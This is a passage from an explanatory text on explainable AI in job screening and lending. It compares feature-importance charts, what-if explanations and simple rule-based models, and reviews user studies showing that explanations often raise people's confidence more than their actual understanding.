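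Another common method, permutation importance, shuffles one factor's values among the applicants and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. This shows how much the factor helps the model predict the target, but a factor can move scores a long way and add little accuracy. Neither kind of overall chart normally shows whether a factor raises or lowers scores, so a manager who sees a bar of 10 for employment gaps still has to find out elsewhere that the model counts them against applicants.

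### Factors that overlap

Charts become harder to read when two factors carry the same information. Suppose the employer's records contain the gap twice, once from the CV and once from payroll data, and the two always match. A model with a weight of −1 on each gives everybody the same score as before. But Ben's bar of −8 becomes two bars of −4, both shorter than the +5 for his certificate, so the gap drops from his second most important factor to joint last. Weights of −5 and +3 would also leave every score unchanged, but Ben would have one bar of −20 and another of +12. A recruiter could reasonably ask how the same ten months both hurt and helped him. Adding up the bars for related factors solves the problem in this case, if somebody knows which factors are related.

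The consequences are more serious when one of the overlapping factors is sex. In the earlier example, recruiters marked every woman down by 12 points, and all the women had gaps six months longer than the men's. If the developers leave sex in the data, the software cannot determine whether the penalty is for sex or for gaps, because 12 points on sex, 2 points a month on gaps, or some of each would fit the records equally well. The chart may then show a long bar for gaps and none for sex. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes such divisions of credit as technically correct but "socially misleading" about where the discrimination comes from.

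Even when the weights are fixed, the Shapley values depend on how the software fills in the factors not yet added, and there are two ways to do this. In the more realistic pool, women's gaps average nine months and men's three, with equal numbers of each. A woman with a nine-month gap scores 6 points less than she would with the average gap of six months. In this example the chart also lists sex, although the model gives it no weight. If the software draws the missing values from all applicants, her bar for sex is 0 and her bar for the gap is −6. If it draws them from applicants who resemble her in the factors already added, the order matters. Adding sex first lowers her expected score by 6, and adding the gap then changes nothing. Adding the gap first lowers it by 6, and adding sex then changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each bar is −3.

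The first chart correctly shows that the model does not use sex, and the second correctly shows that sex predicts the score. An employer accused of discrimination might want to see both, but they look alike, and few managers would know which one they had.

### When methods disagree

The main alternative to SHAP is LIME, which dates from 2016. It generates made-up applicants similar to the real one, gets the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the closest matches counting most. The bars on its chart are the weights in that sum, so each shows roughly how fast the output would change if that factor changed. The simplest version of LIME, applied to the formula that rejected Ben, would recover the formula's weights, which are 10 for the certificate, 3 for experience and −2 for the gap. SHAP, with the average applicant as its reference, puts experience first,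 the gap second and the certificate last. Both charts are correct, but LIME's shows rates of change, while SHAP's shows how much each factor contributes to the difference between Ben's output and the average applicant's. Both may be titled "feature importance".

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) named this problem and reported interviews with 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 21 said they had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. They counted it as a disagreement if the top factors, their order or the direction of their effect differed. Almost none of them compared the lengths of the bars, because they knew that the methods measure different things, which a recruiter can't be expected to know.

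Krishna and colleagues used these answers to build several measures of agreement. The simplest is the proportion of top factors that two charts share. Ben's top two factors are, in order, experience and the gap under SHAP, and the certificate and experience under LIME, so the agreement is one half. If shared factors must also hold the same position in both charts, the agreement is zero. In a separate survey, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. The finding is older and the sample was small, but more recent work has not solved the problem.

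*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model with 17 factors. Eight factors appeared in both methods' top ten, but LIME's most important factor, whether the borrower owned their home outright, came eleventh under SHAP. In the same analysis, the top five factors accounted for 67.4% of the total importance, so a chart limited to those five would leave out about a third of it.

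Methods from the same family can also disagree about lending models. In *XALIGN* (2026), LIME and TreeSHAP, one way of computing SHAP values, both showed that age had a positive effect on the output for the youngest borrowers and a negative one for several middle and older age bands. KernelSHAP, another way of computing SHAP values, showed the same positive effect for the youngest but little effect for other ages. *XALIGN* proposes displaying the methods' agreements and disagreements side by side, so that people trust a bar more when several methods support it. This is sensible for a data scientist, though methods that agree can still share a flaw. Three conflicting charts would probably be worse than one for a recruiter with a few minutes per candidate.

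Preparing the data differently can also change the chart. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of sorting numbers such as age into bands before training. The model's accuracy and its three most important factors stayed the same, but the bar lengths changed by up to 59 times as much as random sampling would explain. The chart would still have worked as a shortlist of factors, but anyone who used it to tell an applicant that age mattered "a little" could have been wrong.

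Changing the model can change even the order in which the factors are ranked. Thackshanaramana compared pairs of models that gave the same yes-or-no answers, using the same explanation method for both, in 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the pairs, the rankings of the factors had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed. The disagreement was mainly between types, such as linear models and those built from decision trees, because a tree can learn a rule like Amira's, in which two factors count only together, and a weighted sum cannot. Models that agree on every yes or no can still give different scores, so some of the disagreement is unsurprising. But an employer that replaced its screening software could get the same shortlist with different reasons shown for it.

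### Bars, waterfalls and words

The design of a chart also affects how much people learn from it. Collaris and colleagues compared a plain bar chart of SHAP contributions with a waterfall plot and a force plot. The waterfall plot starts at the reference output and lays the bars end to end until they reach the person's own output. The force plot packs all the bars onto a single line, so that the positive ones seem to push against the negative ones. Across two experiments, 546 people recruited online looked at predicted house prices in Boston. For each chart, they answered nine questions about which factors mattered most, which raised or lowered the price, and what several factors did together.

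A waterfall plot shows that contributions add up, so the researchers expected it to help with the questions about adding contributions. Overall, it did no better than plain bars. Force plots did worse in the first experiment, particularly when they were the first chart a person saw, and people also found them less informative. Redesigning the waterfall and force plots for the second experiment brought no clear improvement. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend plain bars, whatever the reader's background. People who said they knew more about AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower.

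On one question, 91% of participants used the chart to predict how the price would change if a factor increased, but SHAP contributions alone cannot show that. The experiments did not compare the charts with text or with no explanation, so they cannot show whether any of these charts is better than a well-written sentence.

In earlier studies, people tended to do better with words than with charts. Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert reported in 2021 that lay users preferred visual explanations but understood textual ones better. *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (2024) tested 375 people judging whether statements were credible. Text and audio explanations worked better than graphics, and graphics worked better when people also got text or audio. But *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) found no difference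 between text and a graph for people without expertise, while experts understood the text better.

People can also believe written explanations too readily. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), written explanations led 85 health practitioners to over-rely on an AI system's advice about X-rays, and adding visual explanations reduced the problem. Those visuals marked regions of an image, so the result may not carry over to bar charts. None of these experiments involved job applicants, and the tasks differ so much that the conflicting results are hard to reconcile. Still, there is a fairly good case for combining text and charts. A sentence such as "Compared with the average invited applicant, Ben loses 16 points for his longer gap and gains 5 for his experience and certificate" includes the baseline for comparison, which a bar chart leaves to its caption.

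### Factors that child welfare screeners could use

The study closest to a recruiter's situation comes from child welfare. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A team spends five to ten minutes on each case. The county was introducing a model that scores, from 1 to 20, how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. One of the study's four authors had led the work on the model. When the screeners first tried the score without any explanation, they tended to ignore it if it contradicted their own judgment, and one team said it wished it knew "how we got to the score".

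The researchers built several displays and tested them with 13 of the screeners, who completed 73 case analyses. The screeners rated a chart of each factor's contribution to the child's score as helpful in 91.8% of the analyses. They rated a display for trying out changes to the factors as helpful in 16.4%, and one that showed how past cases with the same score had turned out as helpful in 20.5%. Nobody chose the chart of the factors' overall importance. Decision-makers apparently want to know about the case in front of them, and the screeners suggested keeping the general charts for training.

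The model was a weighted sum, like Ben's, which many researchers regard as easy to interpret. But it used 461 factors, which caused most of the difficulties. Age appeared both as a number and as a series of yes-or-no bands, so an age band could have a long bar while age itself had none. Zytek and colleagues merged the bands and added up their contributions. They cut the default list to ten factors and replaced "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings". They also replaced "positive" and "negative" with the screeners' own terms, "risk factors" and "protective factors", because a positive contribution meant a higher risk of harm.

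Some factors were still confusing after relabelling. One screener noticed that a missing date of birth for both parents had a long bar on the protective side, "which I can't imagine is protective". The bar appeared to reflect the model accurately. The missing dates may have been a proxy for something else, such as a family about whom the county knew little, but the chart could not show that. The label "protective" probably added to the confusion, because it suggests that the factor keeps a child safe, when it was only associated with fewer removals. Zytek and colleagues concluded that using factors people can interpret may matter more than using a simple model.

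The ratings show that the screeners liked the chart, but the study did not measure whether they understood the model or made better decisions. The factor values were synthetic, so there were no real outcomes to compare. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) reviewed 97 user studies and found that explanations generally improve people's sense of understanding but have mixed effects on their actual understanding.

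Some of the screeners' reasons for trusting the model also had little to do with whether it was right. The most common was that the score matched their intuition. Five answers cited the number of factors on the list, as in "very few risk factors". That number partly depends on how the developers divided up the information. Before the merger, for example, a child's age alone could have filled several rows.

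## What-if explanations and scoring rules shown in full

A what-if explanation, which technical papers call a counterfactual, describes the smallest change to a person's information that would flip the result. It shows what would have got Ben an interview, while a factor-importance chart only splits his score into parts. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to explain automated decisions without describing how the model works. In their example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. They meant such explanations for applicants, who may want to understand the decision, contest it or do better next time. Recruiters usually want to know what the model selects for, and what-if explanations are easy to misread for that purpose.

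### The smallest change

To find a what-if explanation, software leaves the model alone and searches for an altered version of the person, x′, who gets the wanted output y′ but otherwise stays as close as possible to the real person, x:

**min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)**

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered person. The first term is a penalty for missing the wanted output, y′, and the second is the distance between the altered person and the real one. The software keeps raising λ, the weight on the penalty, until the output is close enough to y′.

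Ben, as shown earlier, would have reached 60 with a gap of 7 months instead of 10, or with 10 years of experience instead of 8. Which change is smaller depends on how the distance compares months with years. In raw numbers, 2 is less than 3, so the extra experience is the smaller change. If the employer had recorded gaps in years, the three months would count as 0.25 and the shorter gap would be smaller. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest dividing each change by the factor's typical spread among applicants:

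**d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ**

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of factor *k*, which is the median distance between applicants' values and the median value. Suppose it is five months for gaps and two years for experience. The shorter gap then has a distance of 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 and the extra experience has a distance of 2 ÷ 2 = 1, so the explanation would be the shorter gap. If the MAD for experience were five years, its distance would fall to 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 and the explanation would be the extra experience instead, although Ben and the formula had not changed.

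Neither statement shows which factor matters most. The three months and the two years are only the amounts needed to gain six points. If Ben had scored 58, he would have needed only one month less. The certificate appears in neither statement because Ben already has it, but without it he would have scored 44.

The longest gap the formula allows varies with experience. A certified applicant with five years of experience passes only with a gap of two months or less, while one with eleven years can have a gap of eleven months. A recruiter who reads that a seven-month gap would have saved Ben might also miss this and conclude that the model accepts gaps of up to seven months from anyone. If the employer interviews the top ten applicants instead of everyone above 60, the statement about Ben holds only for that month's applicants.

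### True statements that help nobody

Ben would also have passed with nine years of experience and an eight-month gap, and the number of passing combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. The search can give different answers depending on where it starts. Wachter and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an applicant can get several suggestions and pick a realistic one. They note that the most helpful change is not always the smallest, since some things about a person cannot change.

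Their own test shows the problem. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then calculated what changes would give each of five students an average prediction. A cruder distance measure produced answers that included grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The measure above, with race restricted to the two values in the data, produced answers that could be written as readable sentences. One, for a Black student, gave the exam score that would be enough and added the condition "and you were 'white'".

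A what-if explanation that mentions race is useless as advice, but it gives an employer or a regulator evidence that race affects the prediction. The absence of such an explanation proves much less. For example, Ben's formula doesn't use sex as an input, so no what-if explanation of it could mention sex, even if women score 12 points lower on average.

Even a possible change can have side effects, but the formula for what-if explanations alters some factors and holds the others constant. The uncertified applicant who scored 58 would pass with a certificate, but if they left work for six months to earn it, their score would be 58 + 10 − 12 = 56. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out such links because an accurate account of what causes what is hard to build and harder to explain to a lay reader. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) raises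 the related objection that the smallest change according to the formula may not be the one people find easiest. The paper tested how 41 people facing realistic credit applications judged suggested changes, and argues for measures of effort fitted to the individual.

### Do what-if statements help?

Experiments suggest that what-if explanations are harder to digest than Wachter and colleagues expected. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with an AI system's help. Each person got either no explanation, importance scores, ordinary what-if statements, or statements that gave a range for each factor. For Ben, a range would be "any gap of up to seven months, if nothing else changes".

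Only the ranges led to significantly better price estimates than no explanation. Röber and colleagues call this clear evidence that ranges are superior, but that goes too far, because the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. When people later had to predict the AI's output without help, no group did better than the rest. Yet those who had seen ranges chose to rely on the AI more often, at least when they had full information about the house. This did little harm, since the AI was usually more accurate than they were.

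In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, people understood what-if explanations less well than explanations based on factors. People who got what-if explanations also understood the AI's own information less well than people who got no explanation.

Working out the answer to a what-if question yourself is even harder. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested people on a system that makes recommendations to groups. Participants took almost two minutes on each what-if question, about twice as long as they took to predict the system's output, and got fewer right. A likely reason is that each what-if question requires several predictions in a row.

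With an interactive display, the recruiter can shorten Ben's gap from ten months to seven and see the result change from "reject" to "invite". If they then lower his experience to five years, the result changes back, which shows that there is no fixed seven-month limit. But people learn only about the changes they think to try. They can also check a real system this way, by submitting pairs of applications that differ in one respect.

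### Rules that a reader can apply by hand

Employers can also use a model simple enough to show in full. A scorecard gives points for each condition a person meets and compares the total with a cutoff. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), scorecards are common in credit and health care, usually with yes-or-no conditions. In an example for credit card default from *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026), heavy use of credit adds 5 points, a short time in work adds 3 and being young adds 1. The cutoff for a warning is 6, so someone who meets the first two conditions is flagged with 8 points.

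A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions* (Gadzinski and Castello, 2022) gives a very short example for loans. Applicants who have been in their job for five years or less get no loan. The rest get one unless they have ever defaulted.

A rule list is a column of if-then statements in which the first match decides. An employer could replace Ben's formula with this one:

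1. If the gap is longer than six months, reject.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant is certified, invite.
3. Otherwise, if they have at least seven years of experience, invite.
4. Otherwise, reject.

The list rejects Ben at its first line, however much experience he has. Under the formula, two more years of experience would have made up for his gap. The list allows no such trade-offs, which is partly why it is easier to follow. The two models therefore select for different things, even if they agree about most applicants.

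With any of these models, a reader can calculate the result for a new applicant, find a wrong entry in the data, and see which information is not used, all without knowing what the result means. *AtomEx* (2026) describes a test in which people learn a scorecard for an image model. In one scorecard, blue, green and purple parts of the image each earn 4 points, orange parts earn 3 and red parts earn 1, and the model answers yes when the total reaches 4. Anyone can apply this scorecard without being able to tell from it that the model detects prairie chickens.

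### What the full rule leaves out

A complete rule does not explain why it has those weights. For example, one of Lumadjeng and colleagues' loan scorecards adds a point towards default for a high income. A reader can apply this rule correctly without knowing whether the point reflects something real about borrowers, a quirk of the data or a mistake.

The rule also does not show whom it excludes. The loan tree does not mention age, but someone who started work at 18 cannot pass it until after their 23rd birthday.

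Simplifying a model can also change its criteria. Lumadjeng and colleagues reduced equations to scorecards, and to tallies in which every condition counts the same. In one equation for detecting fraud, the weights were 0.56 for sharing an internet address with other accounts, 0.27 for sharing a device, 0.01 for sex and −0.01 for the purchase value, so sex hardly counted. On the scorecard these became 5, 2, 1 and 1 points, because every condition gets at least one. Someone with a shared address and a shared device has 7 points, and the cutoff is 8, so their sex can decide whether they get flagged. The tally requires all four conditions, so it can never flag anyone whose sex doesn't meet the condition.

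The simplified rules lost accuracy too. Lumadjeng and colleagues measured how well each version picked out defaulters among about 395,000 loans, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets 0.10. The full equation, with 42 factors, scored 0.886. A version with about seven factors scored 0.885, but the scorecard scored only 0.329. Most of the loss came from turning amounts into yes-or-no conditions. The cutoffs for those conditions were the medians, and a scorecard built for the purpose would probably do much better.

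In a survey of 36 people, mostly finance professionals and AI researchers, respondents rated the simplified versions easier to understand than the equation, without knowing how accurate each version was. Nearly everyone could say how a given condition affected the prediction, whichever version they saw, so the simplified versions had little room to improve basic understanding.

Such losses are not inevitable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, and argues for using simple models instead of explaining complicated ones. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) found some support for this on school and housing data, where the best simple and complex models differed by about one percentage point in overall accuracy.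 But among the quarter of houses that each model ranked highest, the best complex model was right 85% of the time and the best simple one 78%. Screening depends mostly on which candidates rank highest, so an employer should compare how accurate the models are for that group.

### An experiment with university admissions

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people learn more from changing the input values or from seeing inside the model. The researchers recruited 202 people online and kept the 199 who passed an attention check. About 70% said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. The model was a weighted sum of 15 factors that sorted applicants for a master's degree into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. Two of the researchers graded 100 invented applicants to train it.

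A control group saw only a list of the factors. The other participants used one of four displays, each either open or closed and either interactive or static. The open displays had a bar showing how the weighted factors added up and where the boundaries between the groups lay. The closed ones showed only the applicant's details and the decision. In the interactive versions, people could change the details and see whether the decision changed, while in the static versions they browsed a fixed set of applicants.

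Everyone then answered 12 questions about what the model would decide or which change would help an applicant most. Three concerned factors whose names the researchers had hidden, so nobody could answer from a general belief that good grades help. Participants also rated their own understanding and trust on seven-point scales.

| Display | Correct answers out of 12 | Own understanding (1–7) | Minutes spent | Trust (1–7) |
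|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of factors (control) | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Closed, static | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Open, static | 6.0* | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Closed, interactive | 6.9* | 5.3* | 10.0* | 4.7 |
| Open, interactive | 7.5* | 5.4* | 11.9* | 4.5 |

*\* Significantly different from the control group.*

Cheng and colleagues write that all four displays improved objective understanding, but the gain from the closed, static one was not statistically significant. They estimate the benefit of interaction at about two questions and of openness at about one. Their calculation appears to have counted the control group as users of the closed, static display, which makes both benefits look larger. Comparing only the four displays gives about 1.6 questions for interaction and 0.7 for openness.

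Interaction therefore seems to help more, but people who used it also spent much longer on the task, and some of the gain may come from the extra time. A recruiter with two minutes per candidate might not see that gain. The child welfare screeners described earlier rarely found this kind of display helpful. Even the best group in the admissions experiment got more than a third of the questions wrong.

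Showing people how the model worked raised their scores slightly but didn't make them feel they understood it better. Cheng and colleagues suggest this was because the bar made the model's complexity visible. This is a fairly good result, since an aid that improves answers without raising confidence is better than one that only raises confidence. However, participants who considered themselves more technically literate rated their understanding higher but scored no better.

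None of the displays changed how much people trusted the model. One participant thought it reliable but was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". Others distrusted the factors with hidden names, which were included only for the test.

### Clear models and missed mistakes

A recruiter who can predict a model's output should be better able to notice when the model is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight factors. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people also saw the weights.

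In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-factor model were the best at predicting its output. They did not follow its advice more closely than others did, though doing so would have improved their estimates. Participants also priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the price it predicted was far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who could not, even though the weight explained the error.

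The second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same result. The difference disappeared in the third, where people made their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. This is plausible for the eight-factor model, because people who saw its weights were worse at predicting its output than people who saw any other version. It is a little less plausible for a model with two weights, and people may instead have found the price more convincing once they could see where it came from. Either way, the remedies are simple. An employer can have recruiters form their own view of a candidate before seeing the model's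 output, and the software can flag unusual applications, such as one with a ten-year gap that is probably a typing error.

### Whether simple models are easier to understand

Bell and colleagues showed models of pupils' exam results to 168 people who worked in education, and models of house prices to 168 who worked in real estate. Each participant saw one simple model, with its formula or tree, and one complex model, with or without a SHAP chart. For each model, they predicted one result and named the most important factor. On average, participants did no better on either task with the simple models, and they found them more confusing.

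Trees led many people to misidentify the most important factor. They named the one in the first question or in one of the last, even though the instructions included the correct ranking. In the two-question loan tree, they might well say that time in the job matters most because it comes first.

The result is weaker than it sounds. All participants, including those given the complex models, saw a list of the factors' overall importance, so the experiment tested only whether a formula or tree adds anything to such a list. Each participant answered only one question of each type per model. The question about importance was also confusing, because it showed one pupil or house but asked about the model as a whole. Still, the participants were professionals in the relevant field, and the formula did not help them.

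The more recent *Rules or Weights?* suggests that whether a decision tree or a set of weights works better depends on the model. In its main experiment, 340 people learned about models that judged wine or mushrooms from six factors. With the explanation in view, people predicted the mushroom model correctly 79% of the time from a tree and 66% from weights. Weights worked better for the wine model. When people had to change one factor to flip its answer, they succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with a tree. Trees were also harder to remember once off the screen, which matters if recruiters see the rule only in training.

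The trees and weights in that experiment approximated a neural network, so some of the errors came from the explanations rather than the readers. None of these newer experiments repeated the test with the overpriced apartment, and its result still stands. The disagreement over simple models is probably due to the models' size as much as their type. People did well with two visible weights and badly with eight, and the child welfare model had hundreds. A model that a vendor advertises as "interpretable" may have a few weights or hundreds.

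## What people understand and what they think they understand

In the admissions experiment, the open displays improved people's answers slightly but did not make them feel that they understood more. In a hiring department, it would be more dangerous if recruiters felt that they understood a screening model better when they did not. A recruiter who feels well informed has no reason to ask somebody about the model, as a confused one might. Psychologists had evidence that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to actual understanding well before recruiters were given explanations of screening models.

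### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand how everyday things work, and named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, with each step causing the next. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

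The ratings fell after people tried to explain. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. People notice immediately when they don't know the capital of Peru, but they can easily overlook a missing step in their idea of how a zip works. Rozenblit and Keil thought one cause was that people who can name the parts of a thing assume they know how the parts work together. A screening dashboard makes this mistake easy, because a recruiter who has read "experience", "employment gap" and "certificate" on the screen can name every part of Ben's formula without knowing how it combines them.

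*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers a somewhat different account, in which people replace a hard question with an easier one. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it. Similarly, a recruiter who has used a screening tool for a year knows how to filter the list and find the scores, and might honestly claim to understand the tool well. That claim is wrong if the question was about what raises a score, but the recruiter may have thought it was about how to use the tool.

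People who rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something have not always found a particular gap in their knowledge. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that trying to explain an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion of understanding. A manager who fails to explain how a refrigerator works might therefore become less confident that they understand a screening model, without learning anything about the model.

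### Lenders who overrated their understanding

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to explanations of a model. Their participants played private lenders on an invented platform, where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven factors. The model was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees, so nobody could have read its rule directly.

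The screen looked like a spreadsheet with 16 loan requests. A cell was red if the factor raised the borrower's predicted risk and blue if it lowered that risk, with stronger colours for larger SHAP contributions. People could sort the table, load another 16 requests, or invent a borrower and see the prediction.

The researchers ran the study twice. A moderator first guided 40 people, recruited through a university mailing list, through it by video call, and then 107 people completed it alone online. In both groups, most said they had no practical knowledge of AI. Participants rated their own understanding after each stage on a seven-point scale. A 1 meant they could name the factors, a 4 meant they understood the factors' relative importance, and a 7 meant they also knew how much each value counted and how the factors interacted.

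| Stage just completed | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| Saw predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Explored the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Wrote their own account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Took a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Saw their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants picked which of five risk ranges the model would assign to a borrower, and in two, they picked which of three borrowers it would rate as the most or least risky. Guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so both had learned a little. After seeing the explanations, the online group rated their understanding lower than they had before.

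Writing an account of the model made a clear difference only in the moderated group, where 48% lowered their rating by at least a point. They had spent almost ten minutes exploring the explanations and eleven writing. The online participants spent about four minutes exploring and seven writing, and only a quarter of them lowered their rating at this stage. Taking the test didn't lower average ratings in either group. People apparently couldn't tell from the questions how badly they were doing, and the online group became more modest only when they saw the answers.

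Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they worked, which suggests where the mistakes came from. They looked for cells with unusual colours and made rules from them. One rule was that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, which overlooked the effect of another factor, such as gender. Some participants assumed that more dependants would steadily raise or lower the risk, and called the model illogical when they did not.

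The study is good evidence that people overrate what they have learned from SHAP explanations. It is weaker evidence that the explanations caused the overrating, because ratings were already high without them and every participant had seen them before taking the test. The test also required more understanding than many participants had claimed. Those who chose 4 claimed to know which factors mattered more than others, and someone who knows that could still easily put a borrower in the wrong risk range. Some of the final drop in ratings may be a normal reaction to a low score.

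Written explanations have caused similar trouble. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested whether explanations in ordinary language helped people work out the limits of a system that answers questions about pictures. Even in a simple case, people had difficulty understanding the system accurately.

### HR managers and a copied dashboard

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, surveyed 427 HR managers in Germany and kept the 410 whose responses were plausible. They copied part of a commercial product for ranking job applicants, working from a screenshot in the vendor's advertising. In the screenshot, the top-ranked candidate had an A grade but a much lower skill match than the candidates below, and nothing on the screen explained why.

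Every manager first judged the copied dashboard without explanations. Kalff and Simbeck then randomly assigned each manager to one of three versions that added an explanation. "Important features" named the factors that had influenced the results, but not how strongly. "What if?" gave what-if statements. "Ranking criteria" gave a global explanation, describing in general terms which criteria were important in the model.

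The managers rated both versions they saw for trustworthiness, transparency, comprehensibility, usefulness and whether they could act on the information. The average rating, apparently on a five-point scale, rose with all three aids, from 3.10 to 3.31 with important features, from 2.81 to 3.10 with what-if statements, and from 2.85 to 3.11 with ranking criteria.

Kalff and Simbeck measured objective understanding with five statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills" and "The data foundation is known". The managers could answer "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to each. The table gives the average number of correct answers without and with each aid, grouped by the managers' self-rated AI literacy.

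| Added aid | Low literacy | Medium literacy | High literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| What if? | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

*\* Statistically significant change.*

With the ranking criteria on the screen, every group scored within about half an answer of the 1.67 correct answers expected from guessing. The problem was clearest among managers with medium literacy, because the criteria raised their ratings of the dashboard by about half a point but lowered their scores by about half an answer. The ratings covered trust and usefulness as well as comprehensibility, so they don't measure only subjective understanding, but a vendor's customer survey would probably ask similar questions.

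Surprisingly, the extra information made people worse at reading the same screen. Kalff and Simbeck think the detail overwhelmed them. The managers may also have thought they could learn more from the criteria than they could. Someone who had correctly said "you can't tell" about the data behind the ranking might have switched to "yes" after reading a confidently worded description of what the model looks for. The results for each statement could show whether this happened, but the paper gives only the totals.

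### How far to trust the dashboard results

Five statements about a mock-up are a narrow test. None of the published examples tests whether managers can predict how the tool would rank a new applicant, which is what someone relying on it most needs to know. A manager could get all five right without knowing what the tool selects for.

Everybody also saw the plain version first, and no group judged it twice, so boredom or tiredness may explain some of the lower scores. It can't easily explain all of them, because the managers who got important features went through the same sequence and improved overall. The experiment therefore gives better evidence about how the aids compare with one another than about whether each is better than no aid.

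The large gain from important features is especially uncertain because the highly literate managers in that group started with 1.98 correct answers, while those in the other two groups started with 2.29 and 2.48 on the same dashboard. Kalff and Simbeck call the results astonishing and note that chance can produce such differences even with random assignment. If this group had started at about 2.4, like the others, and still reached 3.35, its gain would have been about 1.0 instead of 1.4. But 3.35 was the highest score any group got with any aid, so some benefit seems likely.

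Some of the smaller effects could be chance. The table contains nine comparisons, and the paper mentions no correction for making so many. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.006. Only the gain just discussed and the fall among managers with medium literacy who saw the ranking criteria (p = 0.004) meet that standard. The evidence against ranking criteria is still fairly strong, because scores fell by a similar amount in all three groups. The evidence against what-if statements comes mainly from the least literate managers, of whom there were only about 30 in each group (p = 0.031).

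The study measured "AI literacy" by how far managers agreed with statements such as "I can explain how AI applications make decisions". On the plain dashboard, the managers who rated their literacy highest got fewer correct answers than those who rated it lowest, in all three groups. Kalff and Simbeck take this as a sign of overconfidence. Similarly, in Cheng and colleagues' study of admissions and Collaris and colleagues' study of charts, people who claimed more technical knowledge did no better or slightly worse. An employer may therefore be wrong to let its self-described AI expert decide whether a dashboard is clear enough.

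The evidence on beginners is less consistent. Ma's survey describes research in which AI novices gained less from explanations than experts did but were more likely to be unjustifiably satisfied with them. In Kalff and Simbeck's experiment, the aids didn't improve the least literate managers' understanding, but they didn't significantly raise their ratings either. Those ratings did rise by 0.2 to 0.3 points, about as much as the average for everyone, so the experiment may have had too few of these managers to detect the effect.

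Few studies could have detected this gap between how people rate their own understanding and how well they answer questions. Of the 97 user studies that Rong and colleagues listed, 22 measured subjective understanding and 25 objective understanding, but only nine measured both. A later section covers a similar gap with fairness dashboards.

### Reading too much into a true chart

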